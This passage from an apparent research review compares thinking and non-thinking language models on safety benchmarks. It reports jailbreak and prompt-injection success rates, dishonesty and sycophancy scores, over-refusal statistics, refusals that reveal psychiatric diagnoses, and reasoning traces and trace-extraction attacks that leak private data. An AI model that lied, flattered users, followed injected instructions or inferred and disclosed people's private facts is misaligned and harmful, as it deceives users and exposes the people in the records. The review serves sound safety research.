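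Even the large differences cannot be attributed to reasoning, because the pairs differ in too many other ways. The Llama pair consists of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and a 49-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, which differ in size, developer and post-training as well as reasoning. The Qwen pair consists of QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialised for programming. This makes the malware and web-script tests especially hard to interpret, because a coding model may be more likely to write whatever code someone requests.

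DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are the best match of the three, though still a loose one. It is also unclear which models the researchers ran, because their table names the December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 but links to a March 2025 update, and names Llama 3.3 but links to the older Llama 3. The March update came out two months after R1 and could have had quite different safety training from the original V3.

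Malware requests and malicious web scripts were the only categories in which the reasoning model did better in all three families. These are the most consistent results in the study and would be worth repeating on a switchable model.

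## What have the leading AI companies published about their own paired models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the company behind Grok, have each published safety results for thinking and non-thinking versions of the same model. The thinking version gave fewer harmful responses in Anthropic's results and in OpenAI's first results for GPT-5. xAI released two pairs of models about two months apart, and the thinking version had better safety results in one pair and worse results in the other.

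The results come from system cards and model cards, in which companies describe their tests of a new model. These cards cover closed models that outsiders can only study through a hosted service. But each company chooses which tests to run and publish, and describes its training only in general terms.

| Pair | Date of card | Do the two versions share weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, standard and extended thinking (also Opus 4) | August 2025 | Yes |
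| gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | No, they are separate models |
| Grok 4 Fast, non-reasoning and reasoning | September 2025 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking | November 2025 | OpenAI presents them as separate models |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking and Thinking | November 2025 | xAI doesn't say |

### Harmful requests at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has published the cleanest comparison. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that extended thinking cut Claude Opus 4.1's rate of harmful responses from 1.55% to 0.94%, and Claude Opus 4's from 3.12% to 2.33%. Each test was a single English request that broke the company's usage policy. Anthropic doesn't give the number of requests, but its margins of error are consistent with about 2,800 responses per mode.

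These effects are small. If the two runs were independent, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.6 points for Opus 4.1 and 0.9 for Opus 4. The Opus 4.1 gap is therefore borderline, and chance could explain the Opus 4 gap. Both models did better with thinking, which makes a real improvement more likely, but the two results aren't fully separate evidence because Opus 4.1 is only a modest update of Opus 4.

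Over-refusal also fell with thinking on, from 0.13% to 0.04% in Opus 4.1 and from 0.09% to 0.01% in Opus 4. These drops are consistent with better safety judgment, but they are well within the margins of error, and the harmless requests were so easy that even the non-thinking mode refused only about one in a thousand. For prompt injection and malicious coding, Anthropic didn't separate the two modes and reported only that Opus 4.1 behaved much like Opus 4.

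OpenAI reports a larger gap between its reasoning and non-reasoning models. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it added known jailbreaks to harmful requests and measured how often each model avoided an unsafe response. The table shows those scores converted to attack success rates. It also includes the previous generation's reasoning model, o3, and non-reasoning model, GPT-4o.

| Type of request | GPT-4o | o3 | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
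|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.3% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Violence | 4.5% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 1.9% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0.5% |

The reasoning model was safer in every category in both generations. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, but the pattern is too regular to be an accident. The cause is much less clear. OpenAI treats gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and compares each model with its predecessor. The two product lines have separate histories, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they share a base model. It does say that reasoning lets its models follow specific safety policies, so the thinking models probably received training in using their reasoning traces this way that the others didn't.

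### OpenAI's gap closed within three months

By November 2025, OpenAI's direct-answer model had caught up on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) uses a harder set of conversations, modelled on difficult examples from real use. The figures below, for four of its categories, are the share of responses that were not unsafe, so higher is better.

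| Category | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit requests | 70.0% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Personal data | 96.6% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Harassment | 68.3% | 81.5% | 83.6% | 74.7% |
| Sexual content | 78.2% | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.5% |

With GPT-5, the thinking model led by 12 to 17 points in three of the four categories. With GPT-5.1, it led by less than a point in one and trailed in two. Part of the change came before GPT-5.1, when an October update to the GPT-5 instant model raised its score on illicit requests to 80.7%. The thinking model also got somewhat worse at handling harassment. As with the two versions of Olmo 3 Think, a few months of further training changed which model looked safer.

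However, GPT-5.1 Instant can think before responding without being told to, and OpenAI doesn't report how often it did so in these tests. If it thought mostly about the difficult requests, some of its improvement could come from thinking.

The choice of conversations could also have affected the gap, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. If more of those cases came from its instant models, the test would have been harder for those models at first, and fixing those failures would have raised their scores quickly. Some categories may also be very small. A score of 96.6% on personal data is consistent with one failure in 29 conversations, in which case the rise to 100% means one more acceptable response.

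### Why xAI's two pairs disagree

The table shows xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) beside xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Lower is better throughout.

| Test | Grok 4 Fast, thinking off | Grok 4 Fast, thinking on | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | Grok 4.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| With a user jailbreak | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| With a system jailbreak | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
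| AgentHarm, harmful tasks answered | 10% | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| AgentDojo, successful prompt injections | 3% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| MASK, dishonest answers | 63% | 47% | 46% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 13% | 10% | 23% | 19% |

Thinking made Grok 4 Fast safer or left it unchanged on every test. The thinking version of Grok 4.1 did worse on every test except the one for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

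The first three rows add little to this contrast. Most of the rates are close to zero, and xAI later found that a mistake in its settings had limited earlier refusal tests, including Grok 4 Fast's, to English. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with several thousand prompts in six languages. This broader test might explain why Grok 4.1 answered more harmful requests than Grok 4 Fast, but not why its thinking version answered more than its non-thinking one.

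The AgentHarm gap is harder to dismiss. If xAI used the same 176 harmful tasks as Lasnier and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Thinking complied with about 25 and the non-thinking version with about 7, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Some of the gap could reflect ability, because a harmful task or an injected instruction may count only if the agent carries it out. xAI doesn't explain the gap.

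I suspect the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, accounts for part of the disagreement. xAI tested Grok 4 Fast with a system prompt that set out its refusal policy and warned against jailbreaks, and observed the model reasoning explicitly about the policy. It tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt, but credits refusals to training on example responses and doesn't mention a written policy in the prompt. Without a written policy, a thinking model has less to check a request against. But differences in training would explain the disagreement equally well. xAI says both modes of Grok 4 Fast use the same weights, but it describes the Grok 4.1 versions only as two "configurations".

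An experiment in the Grok 4 Fast model card supports the first explanation. xAI added a short instruction to answer factual questions truthfully and not mislead the user. Dishonest answers fell from 47% to 21% with thinking on, but only from 63% to 54% with thinking off.

Following instructions more closely can also make a model less safe. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that a system prompt encouraging misuse led to violations in 32% of audit scenarios, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to the newer model's better instruction following.

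### Honesty, sycophancy and factual errors

The dishonesty figures come from MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. The model first answers in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. The tester then asks in a neutral setting what the model believes, and counts a lie if the two answers conflict. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on a gap between two versions is about 4 points, so Grok 4.1's 3-point gap could be chance, but Grok 4 Fast's 16-point gap is too large to be explained by chance.

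MASK may be biased against thinking models because it can only record a lie when the model has a consistent belief to contradict. If thinking makes a model's beliefs more consistent, more of its answers can count as lies. This bias could explain the small gap in Grok 4.1, and would mean that thinking helped Grok 4 Fast even more than was measured.

Sycophancy is the only behaviour on which the thinking version did better in all three pairs with published figures. xAI's test asks a factual question and adds a wrong suggestion from the user, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. The sycophancy rate was 3 percentage points lower with thinking in Grok 4 Fast and 4 points lower in Grok 4.1. On a different test by OpenAI, where lower is better, gpt-5-main scored 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040. Thinking may help because a model that works out the answer for itself has less reason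 to defer to the user. But neither company says how many questions it used, and the differences between generations were larger than those within pairs. Both versions of Grok 4.1 were more than twice as sycophantic as the original Grok 4, which scored 7%.

OpenAI also tested factual accuracy with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, while gpt-5-main answered 46% correctly and 47% incorrectly. The thinking model declined to answer 5% of the time, compared with 7% for gpt-5-main, so its lower error rate came from answering more questions correctly, not from declining more often.

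xAI's card for Grok 4 Fast also includes a test of political bias, in which a language model compares the responses to paired questions and scores the difference from 0 to 1. Thinking lowered the average from 0.89 to 0.79. That is an improvement, but both scores are close to the biased end of the scale.

xAI says that reasoning made Grok 4 Fast more precise about what to refuse, but neither model card for the paired Grok models gives an over-refusal rate. Without that rate, d′ can't be calculated, and the published results don't show whether thinking improved Grok's safety judgment.

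### Fewer comparisons in 2026

xAI changed its comparison in April 2026. For Grok 4.20 it compared a single agent with a multi-agent mode, and did not report thinking and non-thinking results separately. Both versions remained on sale, and Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists Grok 4.20 in reasoning and non-reasoning forms.

Comparing the thinking and non-thinking versions of Grok 4.20 would have been especially useful because xAI fine-tuned the model on examples that reason about the refusal policy, an approach similar to deliberative alignment. Testing the non-thinking version could have shown whether this training still protects the model when it answers without reasoning first.

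The Grok 4.20 results also show that chat tests now reveal little. The single-agent mode answered almost no harmful requests in chat, with or without jailbreaks, but its violation rate on AgentHarm was 30%, and prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time on AgentDojo. The figures for Grok 4.1 Thinking were 14% and 5%. xAI does not explain the increases, and changes in the test setup could account for some of them.

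Changes to the tests also make it hard to track honesty over time. Grok 4.20 had a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, compared with 43% for Grok 4. But xAI had also reported 43% for Grok 4 before the modification. Either the change made no difference to Grok 4's score, or xAI compared Grok 4.20's score on the modified test with Grok 4's score on the original. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under xAI's newer name, SpaceXAI, uses another version, MASK-Rectified.

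OpenAI has replaced tests too. It said in August 2025 that its standard set of forbidden requests had become too easy to show small changes in safety, and that it would soon stop publishing the results. OpenAI's March *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is devoted to the thinking model and divides the content tests into "challenging" and "representative" prompts. Users cannot turn thinking off in the newest Claude models, so only Anthropic could directly compare them with thinking on and off.

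### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Independent testing could fill some of this gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a safety index covering 56 models on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with one of Artificial Analysis' own, which checks whether models still refuse when faced with common adversarial techniques. The index scores models on both harmful requests and harmless ones about the same subjects.

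The index's total score gives refusals extra weight, so a comparison of thinking and non-thinking versions also needs the component rates. Suppose the total is a weighted average in which refusals of harmful requests count three times as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones would score 90. If thinking changed those figures to 97% and 75%, the score would rise to 91.5 because the model had become more cautious, although its d′ would be about the same.

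The index also concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgment, and deliberation might help most with those. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, but it tests closed models through their developers' services, where filters may hide a difference between thinking and non-thinking modes. Results for open-weight pairs should therefore be easier to interpret.

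Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 45 for a "non-reasoning" version of the model on the company's separate intelligence index, but OpenAI's developer guide lists no setting that turns Astra's reasoning off. A researcher would need to know how Artificial Analysis ran that version before treating it as half of a matched pair.

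## Does thinking make a model better at harmful inference?

Thinking makes several models much better at working out private facts. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 19% of question pairs correctly with thinking off and 75% with it on, even though thinking made the model disclose the same facts less often when a user asked for them outright. The evidence that thinking makes dangerous instructions more usable is weaker. Most of it comes from comparing separately trained models, and which model's answers rate as worse depends on how they are scored.

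### How usable the harmful answers are

A few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether a reasoning model's unsafe answers are more harmful than an ordinary model's. It compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 70B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it. It defined an unsafe answer's harmfulness as how much the answer helps someone with bad intentions.

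Their first test used AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests covering risks that government regulations and company policies address. The team kept only the requests that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, so that the two were compared on the same requests. Two reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a response, scored the answers for helpfulness. In both pairs, the reasoning model scored higher overall.

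These scores are only loosely related to real danger. Reward models cannot check whether instructions would work, and they tend to give higher scores to long, well-organised text. Zhou and colleagues found that the reasoning models' answers were usually more detailed and better structured, so some of the gap in scores may come from presentation.

The second test measured phishing skill more directly. Each model exchanged messages with another AI model playing the victim and tried to get it to reveal sensitive information or run malicious software. Llama 3.3 graded the attacker's technique from 0 to 5 in 200 cases.

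| Skill | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | R1 distillation of Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 2.58 | 3.78 | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| Building rapport | 1.70 | 1.86 | 1.09 | 1.68 |
| Argument | 2.23 | 3.03 | 1.63 | 1.91 |
| Average | 2.17 | 2.89 | 1.61 | 1.96 |

R1's average is a third higher than V3's. Refusals cannot explain the difference, because both models attempted the attack in every conversation. Llama 3.3 refused in 4% of its conversations, too few to explain the 22% gap in its pair. That gap could be larger in reality, because Llama 3.3 graded its own messages and models often rate their own output more highly. The grades measure technique and don't show how many real people would fall for the messages.

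Neither pair isolates the effect of thinking, since R1 might be more persuasive even if it answered without a trace.

R1 also gave fewer unsafe answers than V3 on AIR-Bench, 48.4% compared with 61.2%. Under the earlier formula, which multiplies compliance by severity, R1 would be riskier if its unsafe answers were more than 1.26 times as severe as V3's. Its phishing grades were 1.33 times as high as V3's. If its AIR-Bench answers had been worse by the same proportion, its total risk would have been about 5% higher than V3's. This is a very rough estimate, since a grade of 4 doesn't mean twice the harm of a grade of 2, but the effects of fewer unsafe answers and more severe ones could plausibly be close in size.

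R1 gave unsafe answers to 92.6% of requests to help with cyberattacks, and V3 to 85.4%. The distilled Llama model gave more unsafe answers than the original on all four sets of harmful requests tested without jailbreaks.

### A measure that compares answers directly

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, treat the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage that a successful attack does as separate quantities. In their mathematical model, a text covers several topics, and its total harmfulness is

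H = Σ f(P) × h(P)

Here f(P) is how harmful topic P is, and h(P) is how much detail the text gives about it. A reply that mentions a dangerous subject in passing has a high f but an h close to zero.

Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model less likely to comply, but makes its answers more detailed when it does. Their proof that compliance falls assumes that reasoning can lead a model to reclassify safe content as dangerous, but never the reverse. The Qwen3 models that became more compliant with thinking on do not fit that assumption. Their theory also assumes that detail increases, so it cannot show that this happens.

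The experiment is more useful. The team gave three reasoning models and three non-reasoning counterparts 520 AdvBench requests, using an attack designed to draw out detail. Every model complied with at least 94% of the requests, so differences between the answers mostly reflect their content rather than refusals. Judges saw two answers to the same request and chose the one that was more harmful and more specific. Each AI judge compared every pair six times, with the answers in alternating order.

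The table converts the published ratios of wins to losses into the share of comparisons that the reasoning model won, counting a draw as half a win. The last column gives a separate measure, GPT-4's ratings of individual answers from 1 to 5, with the non-reasoning model first.

| Pair | GPT-4 as judge | Claude as judge | Llama as judge | Human judges | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
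| o1 and GPT-4o | 57% | 59% | 53% | 63% | 4.75 → 4.57 |
| QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 51% | 44% | 51% | 4.76 → 4.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 63% | 52% | 50% | Not tested | 4.74 → 4.58 |

In direct comparisons, most judges chose the reasoning model's answer slightly more often. But with at most 150 human comparisons per pair, only o1's lead among the human judges is clearly larger than chance would produce.

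But when each answer was scored separately, all three reasoning models had lower average harm scores than their counterparts. GPT-4 gave the maximum score to 71% of o1's answers, compared with 88% of GPT-4o's. Refusals explain almost none of this difference, because o1 answered 99.4% of the requests. The two scoring methods may disagree because judges who see two answers side by side give more weight to detail. Since the result depends on the scoring method, it doesn't establish that reasoning models give more harmful answers.

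Lu and colleagues also compared models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. This would be better evidence because the weights stay fixed, but they interpret the results inconsistently. In the text, ratios above 1 mean that reasoning made the answers more harmful, while in the chart's caption they mean the opposite.

The cleanest evidence about severity is still the graded test by Gao and colleagues. Thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models' answers harder to put into practice, but it made the largest model's answers riskier.

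Developers can influence the severity of a model's unsafe answers through training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI graded unsafe answers on a four-level scale that combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. Moderate and high-severity answers made up a smaller share of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning model than of those from o3. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 model to help where it safely could, and o3 mainly to refuse. Both models reason before answering, so a reasoning model's failures need not be severe, although the two models differ in more than their safety training.

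Models can also produce dangerous detail that nobody asked for. *More Sail than Ballast*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes reasoning models that analysed how to make a chemical weapon while explaining its scientific background, without recognising the risk. A test with only harmful requests would miss this.

### A test that separates inference from guessing

Private facts are easier to score than dangerous instructions, because a researcher who wrote the records knows the right answer. Otroshi Shahreza took this approach in the test that produced the hospital-portal examples.

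The records describe 60 invented people, three to a prompt, and include details such as a birth date, a social security number and a diagnosis. The 90 scenarios combine five kinds of organisation, three languages for the confidentiality rule and six languages for the user's request.

In each scenario, the logged-in user asks three questions whose answers the model has to derive from the records. Two are the questions described earlier, about an age difference and a mental-health diagnosis. The third, which is new, is about how many of the other people are older than the user.

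A correct answer could be a lucky guess. A model that always answered "no" to the mental-health question would be right about everyone without such a diagnosis. Otroshi Shahreza therefore asked each question again about a *twin record*, identical except for one field that changes the correct answer. In one pair, the original patient has HIV and the twin has bipolar disorder. The model gets the pair right only if it answers "no" for the original patient and "yes" for the twin.

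The models always output the most likely next token, so a model that ignored the changed field would usually give the same answer twice and fail the pair. Even a model that guessed at random each time would get only about 12% of pairs right. It would get a quarter of the yes-or-no pairs, a ninth of the pairs where the answer is 0, 1 or 2, and almost none of the age differences.

The table shows the results first with thinking off, then with it on. The last column covers matching requests in which the user asked directly for the underlying information, such as a birth date or diagnosis.

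| Model | Derived questions answered | Both twins right | Direct requests that disclosed the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 86% → 100% | 26% → 91% | 83% → 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% → 88% | 19% → 75% | 64% → 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84% → 82% | 25% → 69% | 13% → 1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% → 4% | 23% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| Olmo 3 7B (separate models) | 88% → 81% | 12% → 57% | 80% → 68% |
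| Olmo 3.1 32B (separate models) | 56% → 38% | 14% → 20% | 19% → 0% |

With thinking on, both Qwen3 models appear more private on direct requests but much less private on derived questions, so testing only direct requests would be misleading. Qwen3-32B is the clearest case, because it answered about the same share of questions in both modes but got far more pairs right with thinking on. Qwen3-8B answered only about a fifth more often with thinking on, while the share of pairs it got right almost quadrupled.

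The traces show how the models do this. Asked about the patient with HIV, Apertus 8B found the diagnosis, noted that it was a medical condition and not a mental-health one, and answered "no". For the twin with bipolar disorder, it answered "yes". A filter that searches replies for names, numbers or diagnoses would not block either answer, because neither contains any of these.

The Olmo rows compare related models rather than two modes of one model. Otroshi Shahreza lists the "off" models only as Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B, presumably the Instruct versions, so the increase from 12% to 57% also reflects differences in training.

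Apertus does have a switch, but its developers ran the later preference training with thinking off. Thinking mode might therefore have missed some training in what to withhold. That can't be the main explanation for its result, though, because an early checkpoint, from before those stages, already went from 20% of pairs right to 83% with thinking on. (Many replies from that checkpoint ran out of tokens, and these figures leave them out.)

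### Why Gemma 4 did not disclose more

Gemma 4 almost stopped answering the derived questions when thinking was on, even though its traces restated the relevant birth date or diagnosis in more than 60% of cases. A model can therefore use its trace to look up a private fact and still decline to disclose what follows from it. Otroshi Shahreza suggests that the result depends on whether the model uses its trace to calculate the answer or to check the rule.

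Models can make some inferences without a reasoning trace. When Gemma 4 31B answered the simpler yes-or-no questions about whether another person was born before the user, it was correct 96% of the time with thinking off. These questions require comparing two dates, which a capable model can evidently do before it produces its first word. Thinking should matter more when the answer requires several steps or the model is smaller.

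### Comparing fewer disclosures with better inferences

Whether thinking made Qwen3-8B less private overall depends on how harmful a correct inference is compared with a direct disclosure. For every 100 requests of each kind, thinking led to 20 fewer direct disclosures and about 56 more correct inferences. If users make both kinds of request equally often, thinking increases total harm when a correct inference does more than 36% as much harm as a direct disclosure. For Qwen3-32B, the threshold is 27%.

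A confirmed mental-health diagnosis could easily exceed either threshold, but someone's approximate age often wouldn't. The calculation is rough, partly because it treats each correct pair as one disclosure and leaves out correct answers in pairs the model got only half right.

Thinking also improved safety judgment in the same experiment. In the version of the test that lets authorised representatives see another person's data, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's disclosures to genuine representatives from 92% to 96% and cut its disclosures to people not named in the record from 73% to 28%. Its d′, a measure of how well it told the two groups apart, rose from about 0.8 to 2.3. Thinking therefore made the same model much better both at drawing private inferences and at checking who was entitled to the data.

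Thinking did not improve judgment on every check. When a user claimed to be the representative while logged in as someone else, Qwen3-8B disclosed the data 91% of the time with thinking on and 89% with it off. Thinking made Qwen3-32B worse at respecting limits on what a representative was authorised to see. It gave diagnoses to 59% of representatives whose access excluded health data, up from 2% without thinking, and in most of these cases it told the user that it was withholding the diagnoses.

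### How a refusal can reveal a diagnosis

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B refused the mental-health question for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of people without one. For most people without a diagnosis, it answered with a plain "no". A user who knows this can infer from a refusal that the person is more likely to have a diagnosis.

Suppose that 20 of a clinic's 100 patients have a psychiatric diagnosis. With thinking on, the model would refuse to answer questions about 15 of those 20 patients and 20 of the other 80. Since 15 of the 35 refusals would concern someone with a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the user's estimate that a patient has one from 20% to 43%. With thinking off, the model refused for 12% of patients with a diagnosis and 10% of those without, so a refusal would raise the estimate only to about 23%.

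Qwen3-8B refuses less often, but each refusal reveals more about the patient. With thinking on, its refusal rates were 30% and 7%, so in the same clinic slightly more than half of the patients it refused to discuss would have a diagnosis.

This happens because the model reads the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse. If the record shows epilepsy, answering "no" seems harmless. If it shows schizophrenia, the model treats the answer as sensitive and declines. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but together they reveal the information the refusals are supposed to protect.

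Researchers who study privacy in databases found the same problem long before language models. The solution is to decide whether to answer a question without looking at the data. In thinking mode, Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it followed such a policy. It refused every mental-health question whatever the record contained, so its refusals revealed nothing about the record.

An ordinary safety test would miss the problem because it counts every refusal of a harmful question as a success. Even d′ would miss it, because both patients' questions are harmful and the informative difference is between them. Detecting the problem requires varying the secret while keeping the question fixed, as the twin-record test does.

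### What the trace gives away

A trace can also contain private data that is missing from the answer. Otroshi Shahreza ran 630 direct and indirect requests for other people's data. Turning thinking on reduced disclosures in Qwen3-8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but another 22% of replies disclosed the data only in the trace, which brought the total to 65%. Thinking therefore improved privacy only if the trace stays hidden.

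The gap between counting disclosures only in answers and also counting those in the reasoning trace was widest in Olmo 3.1 32B Think. Its answers almost never disclosed a protected record, but half of its replies did when the trace was included. Thinking made Apertus 8B worse by either count, raising its disclosure rate from 69% to 79% in answers alone and to 87% with the trace included. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning did not significantly reduce disclosures in any of them.

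Hidden traces can also leak information on later turns, because some services keep them in the conversation history, where the model can read them. Otroshi Shahreza simulated this by removing the protected record from the prompt after the first reply and asking the model what it had found. In conversations where only the first trace contained the record, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of it in its next answer 8 out of 57 times, and Apertus 8B did so 2 out of 22 times. The other models almost never did.

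Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, had found the same tension between traces and answers by varying how long a model thinks. They gave three reasoning models personal profiles and asked whether it was appropriate to share a detail such as a person's age with a recipient such as a doctor or a restaurant. They made each model think for a fixed number of tokens, inserting a phrase such as "But, wait" when it was about to stop early.

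Lengthening the reasoning trace from 175 to 1,050 tokens made answers more private by an average of 9.85 percentage points. Over the same range, the share of traces that used private data rose by 12.35 points. Two of the models also became 7.8 and 3.5 points less likely to share information that they should have shared, so some of the privacy gain came from extra caution. The inserted phrases may also have contributed, since they encourage a model to reconsider a decision to share.

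Green and colleagues tried to create a zero-thinking setting by filling in the trace with a statement that thinking was finished, but the models sometimes started reasoning anyway. The comparison between short and long traces is therefore more reliable than the one between thinking and not thinking.

Most of the private data that leaked into the traces was copied and required little inference. The researchers labelled 100 traces that contained private data and attributed about 91% of the leaks to the model repeating one or more fields from the profile. When a model has to decide whether to share someone's age, it tends to write the age down first. In the twin-record test, by contrast, the model produces a fact that was not in its instructions.

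Still, the copied data seem to help the models do their tasks. When Green and colleagues replaced private details in the trace with placeholders before the model answered, privacy improved by about 3 points on average, but the models shared about 8 points less of the information they should have. Removing private data from traces therefore makes models less useful, at least when they weren't trained to reason without it.

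Hiding the reasoning trace may not be enough either. The researchers tested an attack that tries to make a model repeat its reasoning. In an average of 24.7% of cases, it revealed at least one private detail that a similar attack on the prompt did not.

Traces can contain dangerous instructions as well as personal data. Zhou and colleagues tested R1 on a set of jailbreaks and rated 33.2% of its answers safe, but only 18.9% of its traces. One trace described ways to break into an organisation's network before R1 identified the problem and refused. Other, less serious traces contained only general information that R1 considered while looking for a safe way to help.

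### When the model has to revise its answer

The effect of thinking on privacy can reverse when the model is instructed to protect privacy. In *Beyond Refusal*, Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026) switched thinking on and off in Qwen3-8B under two conditions. In the first, the model answered the question without further steps. In the second, the model was given safety instructions before it answered, then an evaluator checked the answer for sensitive content and an editor rewrote it, for up to three rounds.

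| Condition | Measure | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Answers with a leak | 74% | 84% |
| No protection | Answer quality, out of 10 | 5.02 | 4.87 |
| Instructions and revision | Answers with a leak | 47% | 42% |
| Instructions and revision | Answer quality, out of 10 | 4.03 | 4.61 |

"Leak" here covers sensitive facts about someone's identity, claims that damage a reputation, and misinformation that could endanger the public. Many of the questions come from fact-checking sites and contain false claims. An answer that invents a reason for a politician's supposed bribe would count as a leak, even though it reveals no private fact.

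Suleymanov and colleagues suggest that thinking increased leaks by helping the model combine harmless public facts into a sensitive conclusion, but they did not test this explanation. Thinking might instead have produced more detailed answers, with more statements for the judge to flag, or helped the model justify a false claim. The twin-record test is much better evidence of inference because it changes one fact and checks whether the answer changes to match.

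The differences between modes are also fairly small. Based on its percentages, the study appears to have used about 200 questions per condition, which would give a margin of error of about 8 points on the 10-point increase and 10 points on the 5-point decrease. Human reviewers agreed with all three of GPT-5's verdicts on unprotected answers only 77% of the time. They checked answers from a different model, but their disagreement with GPT-5 is a reason to treat a gap of this size with caution.

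With thinking on, most of the protection seems to have come from the initial instructions. They reduced leaks from 84% to 53% before any revision, and revision reduced them further to 42%. The study gives no figure for instructions alone with thinking off, so it can't show whether thinking helped the model follow the instructions, revise its answers, or both.

More broadly, the researchers interpret reasoning as amplifying whatever goal the prompt sets. That fits these results and xAI's finding that an instruction to be truthful helped Grok 4 Fast more with thinking on. It fits the twin-record test less well, because Qwen3 had a clear confidentiality rule there and still used its trace to work out the protected facts.

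### Finding where a photograph was taken

Location is another private fact that a model can infer from separate clues. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Two reasoning models had to use visual clues, such as buildings and vegetation, to narrow down the location from a broad region to a specific place. In the threat model, the models can also search the web.

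Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photographs within one kilometre of the correct location and 58.5% within 25 kilometres. GPT-5 mini placed 17.0% and 48.4% within those distances. Gemini cost about 17 cents per photograph and GPT-5 mini about 12 cents, so someone trying to find a particular person could afford to check many pictures.

General features such as climate and terrain mainly helped the models identify the region, while small local details helped them find the exact place. When Shi and colleagues edited a few of those local details to point to a different place, the share of photographs that Gemini placed within a kilometre of the correct location fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. This suggests the models were using those details. But 479 of the photographs came from existing datasets, so the edits could also have stopped a model from recognising a picture it had seen in training.

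These figures show that reasoning models can find people's locations, but they don't include a comparison with thinking off. Much of the result could come from the models' knowledge of places, their ability to interpret images and their access to the web. A cleaner test would use newly taken photographs and compare an open model that accepts images with thinking on and off. The prompt would need to ask only for the location, because instructions to list clues and narrow down the options make a model write out its reasoning even with thinking off.

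## Does thinking improve a model's judgment of what to refuse?

Thinking seems to have more effect on how readily a model refuses disguised or misleading requests than on how well it judges them. A Princeton University team found that thinking made three of four open models more compliant and the fourth more cautious. None got better at handling both harmful and harmless requests. Researchers at Apple found that thinking made most models that screen other people's text slightly more accurate, but these models caught far less unsafe text when almost no false alarms were acceptable.

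### Predicting a refusal before the trace begins

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, a Princeton study by Narutatsu Ri, Abhishek Panigrahi and Sanjeev Arora, tested Qwen3-8B, the 7B Olmo 3 Think, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model received 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. The harmful prompts were 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 500 expert-written prompts from FORTRESS about threats to national security and public safety. The harmless prompts came from three collections that test for unnecessary refusals. Four automatic judges read only the final answers.

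The table shows how often the models refused with thinking on, and the d′ that follows from those rates.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
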